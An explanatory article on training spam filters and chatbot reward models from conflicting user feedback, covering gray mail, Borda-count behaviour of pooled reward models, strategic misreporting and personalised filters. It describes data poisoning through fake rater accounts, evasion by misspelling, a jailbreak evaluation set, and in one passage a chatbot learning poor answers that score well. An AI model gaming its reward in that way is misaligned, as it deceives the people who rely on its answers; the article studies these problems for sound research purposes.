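# Learning from pooled and personalised human feedback when users disagree and adversaries adapt

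## How systems learn from user reports, and three reasons why reports conflict

Many computer systems that sort or write text learn from the people who use them. Mail services train their spam filters on messages that users report as junk. Companies that build chatbots show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones people picked. Some social networks ask users to rate posts and use the ratings to decide what to display. Anyone whose report, rating or comparison is used in training is a rater, whether the company pays them or they are ordinary users.

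User reports conflict because raters make mistakes, raters want different things, and some raters lie to steer the system. Designers can train one pooled model on everyone's feedback and apply it to all users, build personalised models whose output for the same item can differ between users, or combine the two. Which approach works depends largely on why the raters disagree, which is usually unknown.

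### From a click to a spam filter

Cormack's survey *Email Spam Filtering* (2006) defines spam as "unwanted communication intended to be delivered to an indiscriminate target", despite measures to stop it. A filter sends each incoming message either to the inbox or to a junk folder. Users can report junk in the inbox or good mail in the junk folder, but Cormack expects them to do so mainly when reporting is easy and they think it will help. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that the filter was right. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, when a user clicks "Report spam", Gmail moves the message to the Spam folder and sends Google a copy, which it may analyse. Google describes its filtering as "machine learning powered by user feedback".

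The textbook version of such a filter is simple enough to work through by hand. In a linear filter every word has a weight, positive if it points to spam and negative if it points to good mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold t. Write x for a list with a 1 for each word the message contains and a 0 for each word it lacks, and β for the list of weights. The filter then blocks when

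β · x > t

The weights come from the clicks. A spam report becomes the label 1 and a rescue from the junk folder becomes the label 0. In one method that Cormack describes, logistic regression trained one message at a time, the filter first turns the score into a probability that the message is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·x))

Once the label arrives, the filter corrects the weight of every word in that message:

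new weight = old weight + δ × (label − p)

Here δ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a message contains "offer" (weight 0.9), "unsubscribe" (0.4) and "minutes" (−0.8). The score is 0.5 and p is about 0.62. With δ at 0.1, a spam report raises each of the three weights by about 0.04, and a rescue lowers each by about 0.06. The rescue moves the weights further because it contradicts the filter's prediction that the message was probably spam. In a pooled filter, the new weight for "offer" applies to every later message that contains the word, whoever receives it.

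### From a choice between two answers to a chatbot

Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, rather than whether a single answer is good, because comparisons are easier to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

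From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this is logistic regression, as in the spam filter, but the inputs are the differences between the two answers' features instead of the words of a message. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

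The chatbot then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, the chatbot could learn to give poor answers that score well, so the developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumptions.

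### Ten recipients and one newsletter

Ten people receive the same newsletter. Six report it as spam, and the other four move it from the junk folder back to the inbox.

A linear filter trained only on these ten labels will settle at p = 0.6 for the newsletter, where the six upward corrections and four downward ones cancel. A reward model behaves the same way. If six out of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit scores A higher by the natural logarithm of 6/4, about 0.4 points. Ten people who all slightly preferred A but wavered when they clicked could have produced the same figure. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it cannot represent a group in which six people firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B.

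The four may simply have made a mistake. Even careful people do. Cormack cites a researcher, Yerazunis, who sorted the same 1,900 messages twice, reading each in full, and contradicted himself on three of them. Ordinary users in a hurry presumably make more mistakes, and spammers write subject lines to mislead them.

Reports may also conflict because some users want a newsletter that others consider spam. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) worked with 3.2 million messages from a large mail service and identified newsletters and business mail as the types of mail that users most often disagree about. Researchers use the term "gray mail" for messages that some recipients reasonably call spam and others reasonably want.

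The four may instead be accounts that the sender runs. Anyone can open an account with a free mail service, and Attenberg and colleagues warn that spammers do so to train the filter to let their messages through.

Genuine disagreement between users is easy to overlook as a reason for conflicting reports. Virus Bulletin's *Reflections on CEAS 2009* (2009), a report from an anti-spam conference, attributes incorrect training labels to user error or to a spammer who is able to label messages. Neither explanation covers a recipient who likes a newsletter that others report as spam, because that recipient's label is not incorrect. A count of mismatched labels also cannot show whether users made mistakes or had different preferences. Cormack's survey puts the share of messages on which people seriously disagree at perhaps 3%, and elsewhere gives 3% as the rate at which Hotmail users misjudged their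 own mail, citing the same study by Yih and colleagues for both figures.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the four users were mistaken, the operator should correct their labels, which makes the count ten to nil, and block the newsletter for everyone. If they want the newsletter, every label is correct, and the operator should personalise by blocking it for six people and delivering it to four. If the accounts belong to the sender, the operator should discard their labels, which leaves six to nil, and probably distrust whatever else those accounts have reported.

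Applying the wrong repair does damage. If the operator corrects or discards the labels of sincere readers, four people lose mail they asked for. Personalising for people who made a mistake can be worse, because if the newsletter is a disguised fraud, the operator now delivers it to the four people it fooled. If the operator mistakes the sender's accounts for readers with unusual tastes and keeps their labels in a pooled model, the sender controls 40% of the vote on his own newsletter.

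The six users who marked the message as spam deserve the same scrutiny. Some may have subscribed last year and forgotten. Google advises users to click "Unsubscribe" when they no longer want mail that they signed up for, but a user in a hurry may press the spam button instead. Others may be among the malicious users who, Cormack notes, deliberately mark good mail as spam so that a shared filter will block it. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs information beyond the ten labels, such as what else the same accounts have reported or how people answer when asked a second time.

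### Evasion, poisoning and strategic misreporting

A sender who wants the newsletter delivered can change the newsletter instead of using fake accounts. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen, and its terms are now the usual ones. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters an item so that the existing filter lets it through, for instance by writing "viogra" instead of "Viagra". In poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data used during training and uses it to shape the next model. In a system that learns from its users, this mostly means supplying false feedback, as the sender's four accounts do when they rescue the newsletter.

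An attacker can sometimes poison a system without having an account on it. NIST also describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples but has no control over their labels. Spammers can try something similar by sending messages designed to mislead a filter that learns from recipients' honest reports. Cormack lists misleading a learning filter among the possible aims of spam.

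Strategic misreporting comes from genuine users who misstate their preferences to bring the pooled result closer to what they want. Suppose one of the four likes the newsletter but considers the same publisher's advertising junk. She suspects that reports against the advertising will cause the filter to treat the newsletter as junk too, so she marks both as not junk.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define strategic rating precisely for chatbots. Each rater has true preferences, θ*, and an honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with θ*. A strategic rater answers according to different preferences, θ̃, picked because a model trained on them will better satisfy θ*. Raters in this framework choose which preferences to answer from but cannot flip single answers afterwards. Kleine Buening and colleagues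 rule out such flips because a rater who makes them may only be correcting mistakes, which would make manipulation harder to distinguish from error.

The operator can justifiably discard a poisoner's reports. A strategic rater is harder to deal with because the operator should still take her real preferences into account. Kleine Buening and colleagues judge a trained model by its average benefit to all the raters, including the one who lied. Discarding her feedback would remove her legitimate preference along with the lie.

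### Why filters are compared at a fixed rate of lost mail

A filter can block good mail or let spam through, and users do not consider these errors equally bad. Spam in the inbox is a brief annoyance, unless it is fraudulent or carries a virus. Users may never see good mail that goes to the junk folder. Cormack contrasts an airline ticket receipt, which a traveller will notice is missing and track down, with a message from a spouse to "come home right away", which the recipient would not know to look for.

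Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a filter makes. If 95% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore report the false positive rate, which is the share of good mail that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate, which is the share of spam that it lets through. Raising the threshold t blocks less good mail but lets through more spam.

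The share of spam a filter catches means little without the share of good mail it blocks. Cormack gives typical values, estimated by assuming a regular trade-off between missing spam and blocking good mail. A strong filter that misses 10% of spam when it blocks 0.1% of good mail will miss about 1% when allowed to block 1% of good mail. A weaker filter misses 30% and 4% at the same two settings. Comparing the strong filter at the 0.1% setting with the weaker one at the 1% setting would make the weaker filter look better, because it would miss 4% of spam while the strong one missed 10%.

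The remedy is to compare how much spam filters let through when they wrongly block the same share of good mail. Attenberg and colleagues measured how much spam each of their filters caught when it blocked 1% of good mail. That rate is fairly high. Someone who receives fifty good messages a day would lose one every two days, compared with one every twenty days at 0.1%.

To calculate either rate, researchers need an answer key that labels each message as spam or good mail. Cormack, like the field generally, assumes that every message is one or the other, but concedes that nobody can determine which with certainty for all messages. A filter that blocks all ten copies of the newsletter has made no errors if the key lists it as spam, and ten if the key lists it as good mail. Going by the recipients' own clicks, it has made four.

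### What each research tradition takes as given

Three bodies of research bear on the problem, and they start from different assumptions about who is at the other end.

Researchers who study spam filtering assume an opponent. Spammers install common filters, such as the open-source program SpamAssassin, and test their messages against them before sending. Researchers are much more trusting of the users who label messages. Cormack lists accurate labels on the training messages among the common assumptions in filter experiments, although he knows that users mislabel mail by accident and on purpose.

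Preference learning, the approach used to train chatbots, assumes that raters are sincere. Kleine Buening and colleagues review the work on training from people with conflicting preferences and find that all of it assumes the feedback is truthful. Some of these methods maximise average satisfaction and others protect the worst-off group, but both kinds treat a rater who disagrees as someone to satisfy. Applied to the newsletter, such a method would look for the best way to serve the four, including any the sender had invented.

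Robust learning methods are designed to give nearly the right result even when a limited share of the participants, or of the samples they supply, is arbitrarily wrong, without assuming anything about motives. In one such study, Mandal and colleagues let an adversary manipulate a fixed fraction of the samples, including both the feedback and the descriptions of what the raters were comparing. The guarantee depends on that limit, so a method built to withstand 10% corruption offers none if all four rescuers, who make up 40% of the raters, are fakes. If they are sincere, the method may still suppress them, because its assumptions provide no way to tell an honest minority from an attack.

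## What one pooled model learns when users disagree

If a share p of a message's recipients consider it spam, a pooled filter is wrong for the 1 − p who want the message if it blocks it, and wrong for the p who do not if it delivers it. Its error rate on that message is therefore at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. For the newsletter that six of its ten recipients reported, the minimum is 40%. Neither more training data nor a better algorithm can lower this minimum as long as everyone receives the same verdict.

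### How much mail is gray

Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how often recipients disagree at Hotmail. Each day Hotmail asked more than 200,000 volunteers to each label at most one of their own incoming messages as spam or good, including messages on their way to the junk folder. To see whether people disagreed about the same message, the researchers had to match its copies, which often differ slightly. They computed a signature for each message from the words it shared with a fixed list of important words, and grouped messages with matching signatures into campaigns.

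Among 2,672,222 messages from April and May 2007, Chang and colleagues found 41,068 campaigns of at least five messages, totalling 848,153 messages. Recipients unanimously called 28.6% of the campaign messages spam and 4.6% good. The other 66.8% belonged to campaigns with mixed labels, though some of those labels must have been mistakes. A stricter count, which included only campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam, still covered 25.4% of campaign messages. By these two counts, gray mail made up between 8.1% and 21.2% of all the mail in the sample. Chang and colleagues consider this an underestimate because their method misses small campaigns. But one mistaken label in an otherwise unanimous campaign of five puts its spam share at 20% or 80%, so even the stricter count may include some mistakes.

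The stricter count covers about 215,000 messages, and any verdict on them is wrong for at least a fifth of the recipients. Even a pooled filter that always sides with the majority would therefore make at least roughly 43,000 errors, or 1.6% of all mail. The paper reports 41,068 errors for such a filter, but this is probably a mistake, because it is too low to fit the paper's gray mail count and exactly equals the number of campaigns.

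An operator who regards dissenting labels as mistakes would replace them with the majority's label. Chang and colleagues tried this with a filter trained on 184,337 campaign messages and tested on 50,841 later ones. Replacing the training labels barely improved the filter. Its measured performance improved a great deal when they replaced the test labels, but only because those labels no longer recorded who disagreed with the majority, and the people who disagreed would still have received the wrong verdict.

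The researchers also tested a pooled filter on mail from "mixed senders", internet addresses for which recipients had labelled 20% to 80% of past mail as spam. This mail is only a rough stand-in for gray mail, because some of these addresses forward a mixture of obvious spam and obvious good mail. The filter caught 38.2% of the spam when it blocked 10% of the good mail, whereas blocking messages at random would have caught 10%. That is a poor result for a filter allowed to lose so much good mail, ten times the rate at which Attenberg and colleagues compared their filters. Adding a simple model of each user improved it considerably.

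More recent figures are hard to compare with these. In *Shades of Gray*, Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2014) counted 3.3 million gray messages among 11.2 million that companies received in 2011 and 2012. They called a message gray when automated filters could not classify it with confidence, whether or not its recipients disagreed about it. They also cite a 2012 Hotmail estimate that gray mail caused 75% of spam complaints.

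### Why a pooled reward model ranks answers by average win rate

A pooled reward model, which has to rank many possible answers, does not always give most people what they want, whereas a filter that follows the majority does.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is one example, because developers normally pool comparisons without telling the model who made them. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats each of the others.

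The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair of options compared equally often, and a model free to give any option any score. The result holds because training settles when the upward and downward corrections cancel, as they did for the newsletter at 0.6. Here that happens when every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For option A, adding up over all the options X:

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(X)))) = Σ P(A preferred to X)

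The sums can include A's comparison with itself, which counts as half a win on both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of the option's score for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose that 100 raters compare three answers. 55 of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Each answer's score is its average win rate against the other two. A scores 55%, because it beats both B and C in 55% of comparisons. B scores 72.5%, because it beats A in 45% of comparisons and C in all of them. C scores 22.5%, because it beats A in 45% and never beats B. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to give answer B, although a majority of raters put A first.

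Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these win rates gives scores of about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A will beat B 37% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. No set of three scores can match all three comparisons, and the best fit reverses the one between A and B. If the developers had never shown raters answer C, the model would have ranked A above B, in line with A's 55% win rate. In practice, developers do not compare all possible answers equally often, so a reward model's ranking may depend on which answers they happened to generate.

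Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, the model ranks options by their average value to the raters if the variation between raters has the same distribution for every option. Tired or hurried raters might produce variation of this kind, but groups that want different things generally do not, because they disagree mostly about particular answers.

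### How disagreement creates a reason to lie

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward dishonesty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem. In the example, the 55 raters can get their favourite answer, A, by reporting the order A, C, B, which falsely ranks B below C. B then no longer wins all its comparisons with C, so B's average falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, while A stays at 0.55 and wins.

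| What raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | B |
| The 55 report A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| The 55 report A, C, B and the 45 report C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.725 | C |

This is strategic misreporting as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, and no single rater's feedback looks odd. Nobody in the example would have had a reason to lie if everyone had ranked the answers the same way.

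A overtakes B only if at least 36 of the 55 tell the lie, and the lie can backfire. If the 45 expect it, they can lie too, reporting C, B, A to make C the winner. They prefer C to A, but C is the answer the 55 like least. An operator who sees only the reports in the table's last row would conclude that everyone prefers C to B, when nobody does. Strategyproof training rules, which are designed to make honesty every rater's best choice, address this problem directly.

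### Predicting a spread of scores instead of one

A reward model could at least record that raters disagree. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve. The probability that raters prefer A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

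where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The other version divides the scale into ten possible scores and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent two separate camps. Developers train both versions on ordinary comparisons, without recording who made them.

The researchers tested the method on conflicting instructions rather than tastes. They used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. At first the models could infer the instruction from the question, because most of the harmlessness questions invited bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so the models could no longer infer the instruction this way.

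They then took 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content it should refuse. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. A reward model that scores the harmful answer higher would presumably teach a chatbot to give it.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
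| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread helped only when the researchers used a cautious rule that ranks each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. When they ranked answers by average score, both new models did worse than the standard one. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its bottom 1% of scores fall below about −1.3, while the refusal's fall below about 0, so the cautious rule picks the refusal.

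The best result cut harmful choices from 47 to 25 out of 187. The experiment measured only reward models' scores and did not test attacks on a chatbot trained with them. The cautious rule also disadvantages minorities. Its mean-and-spread version uses a bell curve, which is equally wide on both sides, so it lowers the score of an answer that a few raters love and the rest hardly mind.

It's also unclear how far to trust the predicted spreads. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula above leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. They add two labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put an answer above the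 low bar but only 16% put it above the high one, its mean must be 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.5.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and chatbots on four datasets where raters disagreed. They generated the extra labels with other reward models or language models because existing datasets rarely include them. The spreads therefore partly reflect those models' scores instead of people's opinions.

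### Why raters disagree, and whether reward models detect it

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that include each rater's individual judgments. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

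The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and raters split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Format was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs respectively, and ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or judged less serious, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

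They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, contrary to the usual practice of treating it as noise. The evidence supports this, but with some caution, because they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately when sorting the same pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters answer without a stable preference, which developers should check for before deciding how to combine the answers. For example, someone who prefers the shorter necklace answer might have a lasting taste for it or might choose differently next week.

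Reward models with a single score per answer did not detect which pairs of answers divided people. Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of a disputed pair, then measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. Bradley-Terry models got this right 44% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and training them on every rater's choice instead of the majority's did not help. For a model trained on raters' five-point scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they were strongly split. A chatbot trained with that model would be pushed towards one answer nearly as strongly in both cases.

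Models that predict a spread did slightly better. The original mean-and-spread training of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached a detection score of 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it was noticeably worse than the standard models at predicting which answer raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and the strength of each preference, which raised detection to 62% and 58% and restored the lost accuracy. Their best detector predicted the full distribution of five-point scores and reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

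A model that predicts scores as a single bell curve can only widen the curve, whether raters are polarised or merely unsure. More flexible models may improve on this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a method whose predicted score distributions can have several peaks, and do so more often for answers on which human ratings are polarised.

Language models that judge answers in place of people have the same weakness. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing between its users, for instance by asking what an ambiguous request means. But on such requests, answers that asked for clarification got an average of 6.9 out of 10 from the judge, while answers that covered several interpretations got 8.5, so a developer who relied on those scores would train the chatbot to stop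 asking.

### Choosing between the average, the majority and the worst-off group

An operator who knows that users disagree still has to decide whom to satisfy. Liu and colleagues regard deciding what a pooled model should estimate as the central statistical problem, ahead of how to estimate it, and they leave that decision open.

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why the choice matters. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and must decide how much the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. Most of the company's customers, say 80%, have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose the two groups value three versions of the chatbot as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are invented for illustration.

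| Version | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Mentions it briefly | 9.5 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Explains it in full | 7 | 10 | 7.6 |

The majority chooses the version that leaves out the grant, while the brief mention has the highest average score. Explaining the grant in full is best for the worst-off group, which scores 7, compared with 6 or 2 under the other versions. A standard reward model would also rank the version without the grant first, because that version wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the others.

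Maximising the average takes account of how much people care, and it suits spam filtering. Suppose six of ten recipients report a newsletter and the other four want it. If losing a wanted newsletter is more than one and a half times as bad as receiving an unwanted one, delivering it to all ten does less total harm than blocking it.

Comparisons do not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Raters in both populations split evenly between A and B, so no algorithm can determine from their choices which answer has the higher average.

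Developers can respond by collecting ratings, since a model fitted to them by least squares recovers the average. That works only if a rating of 4 means roughly the same to everyone, and it gives raters a reason to exaggerate. A fixed scale limits the exaggeration but does not remove it. Even if everyone rates honestly, a small group with extreme preferences may pull the average toward its own views.

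Majority rule does not require comparing one person's scores with another's, and a rater gains nothing by exaggerating a preference between two options. The main objection is that the same minority can lose every time, however much is at stake for it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority labels can under-represent some social groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts that people had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, argues that majority labels also make models overconfident about the cases people disagree about. The study covers one dataset with three raters per post, too few to distinguish a principled dissenter from someone who misread the post.

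Operators can meet part of this objection by training on the share of votes each option received, so that a narrow win does not look like a unanimous one. The minority still loses, but the operator can see where it does and treat those cases separately. Operators who want majority rule must apply it deliberately, since an ordinary reward model follows Borda count and would choose B in the example of the 100 raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model trained to predict the winner of each pair can support other voting rules without new data. One such rule would choose A in that example, because it picks the option that wins the most head-to-head votes. With three or more options, however, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no option beats all the others.

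A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains for the worst-off group, which protects minorities that both other aims can sacrifice. Critics can point out that, in the table, moving from a brief mention to a full explanation takes 2.5 points from each of 80 students to give 4 points to each of 20. They can add that the rule would require the same change if the low-income group were a single student. A defender can reply that the 80 still score 7, and that extra text is a small nuisance, while missing a grant may decide whether a student can afford college. The operator can also set a minimum size for the groups that count.

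The rule depends on knowing who belongs to which group, which pooled comparisons do not record. Outsiders often cannot check which groups took part. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that the developers of major models had almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. Letting users declare their own groups invites abuse. A sender who opened enough accounts to form a group of dissatisfied newsletter readers would get his newsletter delivered to everyone. He would not need to outnumber the real recipients, because the rule serves the least satisfied group.

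## Personal models that share data, and users' own rules

If ten recipients disagree about a newsletter, an operator could give each of them a filter trained only on their own clicks. This works very well for someone who labels a lot of mail. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh tested such a filter on 266,424 messages that one person received between July 2008 and March 2009. The filter set aside the 3,843 messages with the least certain classifications for the recipient to label. A commercial webmail service that filtered the same mail without feedback blocked 4.24% of the good messages and missed 0.81% of the spam. At the same rate of blocked good messages, the personal filter missed 0.04% of the spam.

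That recipient had about fourteen messages a day to label, and hardly anyone labels that many. The Yahoo data that Attenberg and colleagues used contained an average of eight messages per user over two weeks. A few users supplied many labels, and a great many supplied few or none. The researchers left purely personal filters out of their published results because those filters performed so badly for users with little training data.

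Most practical methods therefore combine a part trained on everyone's feedback with a personal part that only needs to capture how one user differs from the rest.

### Yahoo's hashing method

In the filter that Attenberg and colleagues built, each word has a shared weight and, for each user, a personal weight. The score of a message x for user u is

score = (w₀ + w_u) · x

where w₀ is the list of shared weights and w_u is the user's own list. Storing these lists is the difficulty. With 400,000 users and 40 million distinct words, there are 16 trillion possible personal weights, and the real service had hundreds of millions of users.

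The researchers avoided storing the lists separately by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number within a chosen range. The same text always gives the same number, and different texts are spread roughly evenly over the range. Each number identifies a bin, and the filter keeps one weight per bin, however many users and words there are.

Suppose a user called Barney receives a message containing "viagra". The filter hashes the word twice, once alone and once joined to his name as "barney_viagra", and the two strings normally land in different bins. It does the same for every other word and adds up the weights of all the bins. A second hash function gives each string a plus or minus sign, so that when two strings land in the same bin, their effects cancel on average.

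Attenberg and colleagues imagine that Barney likes mail containing "viagra" while most users do not. If the shared weight is 1.2 and his personal weight is −1.5, the word adds 1.2 to the spam score for other users but subtracts 0.3 for him. (The numbers are invented.)

Training produces this split without anyone specifying it. When Barney moves a message out of the junk folder, the correction lowers both the shared weight and his personal one. Reports from thousands of other users then raise the shared weight again, but they don't affect "barney_viagra" unless one of their own words happens to share its bin. His personal weight keeps falling until the filter delivers the mail he wants.

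Words constantly share bins. With 2²² bins, about 4.2 million, each bin corresponds to nearly four million possible combinations of user and word, but most of those combinations never occur in any message. The filter is also trained after hashing, so a bin whose texts suggest opposite labels tends to get a weight near zero, and the filter relies on the other words in the message.

The researchers trained the combined filter on ten days of mail, tested it on the next four, and compared it with a pooled filter that had 2²⁶ bins, more than the number of distinct words. When both blocked 1% of good mail, the combined filter with 2²² bins let through 30% less spam than the pooled one. With far fewer bins, collisions between personal words made the combined filter worse. The pooled filter needed far fewer bins, and was only 8% worse with 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) than with 2²⁶. Yahoo kept its actual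 catch rates confidential, so the 30% could mean that the share of spam missed fell from 10% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.7%.

An average improvement could have come entirely from the few people who label a lot, so Attenberg and colleagues grouped users by how many labels they had supplied during training. With few bins, active users gained at the expense of the others, but once there were enough bins, even users with no training labels received less spam than under the pooled filter. The researchers attribute this to personal weights absorbing unusual tastes and false reports, which leaves the shared weights closer to what most people agree on. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Measuring errors requires labels on the test messages, so people who never label anything were presumably missing from the comparison.

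### Users who label at random

To test the method on bad feedback, the researchers used a public collection of 75,419 messages from one mail server. They replaced the labels of 0%, 20% or 40% of the recipients with random ones. The random labels made both filters worse, and both needed more bins to approach their best performance. With enough bins, the combined filter clearly outperformed the pooled one at both 20% and 40%.

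Random labels are harder for this method to handle than deliberately reversed ones. If a user labels all spam as good and all good mail as spam, the labels still follow a pattern, which the personal weights can learn by cancelling the shared weights and adding their opposites. The damage then stays largely within that account. Random labels have no connection with the words in a message, so the personal weights never settle, and each correction disturbs some bin that other users' words may share.

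The experiment provides less evidence about a spammer who wants to get one campaign delivered. He can open thousands of accounts and rescue a single message from the spam folder of each. Every rescue lowers the shared weights a little, and these changes add up across accounts. Personal weights might have absorbed the changes if the rescues had all come from one account, but each account has its own personal weights and makes only one rescue.

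### A personal threshold for gray mail

Chang and colleagues personalised the Hotmail filter with one number per user, the estimated share of that user's incoming mail that is spam:

P(spam | u) = (spam messages to u + β × P(spam)) / (all messages to u + β)

Here P(spam) is the share of spam in everyone's mail, and β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much weight this pooled figure gets. A user who has given no feedback gets the pooled figure. As the user labels more mail, their own figure increasingly outweighs it.

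The filter combines this estimate with its score for the message's content, which has the same effect as giving each user a different threshold:

threshold for u = ordinary threshold + log-odds of P(spam) − log-odds of P(spam | u)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the Hotmail sample, 58.1% of messages were spam. For a user who labelled nine of ten messages as spam, the estimated spam rate would be 87% and the threshold would fall by about 1.6, so the filter would block more. For a user who labelled two of ten as spam, the estimate would be 23% and the threshold would rise by about 1.5.

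On 1.9 million messages from mixed senders, the personal threshold raised the share of spam caught from 38.2% with the pooled filter to 60.8%, with 10% of good mail blocked in both cases. That is a large gain for one stored number, but part of it may not reflect users' tastes. Some people receive more spam because spammers have their addresses, and the estimate rises for them too.

The test also assumed that the operator knew the label of every message a user had received during training. In a second test, Chang and colleagues used only simulated clicks on the junk button. They estimated each user's spam by combining the messages the user reported with those the filter had probably blocked correctly. When users reported a fifth of the spam that reached their inboxes, the catch rate rose from 37% to 43%. Adding an estimate of unreported spam helped when users seldom reported spam and hurt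 slightly when they reported most of it.

A personal threshold makes the filter stricter or more lenient about all mail, so it cannot represent a wish to receive a bookshop's newsletter but not a casino's. A user who gets a lot of spam but wants one newsletter may lose that newsletter, because the threshold falls for all mail.

### Personal filters with a few dozen features

In *Going Mini* (2009), Sculley and Cormack looked for a compromise between one number and millions of weights. They trained filters with 2 to 64 features, each recording whether a certain four-character string appeared in the message. A mail service can keep a filter this small in memory for every user.

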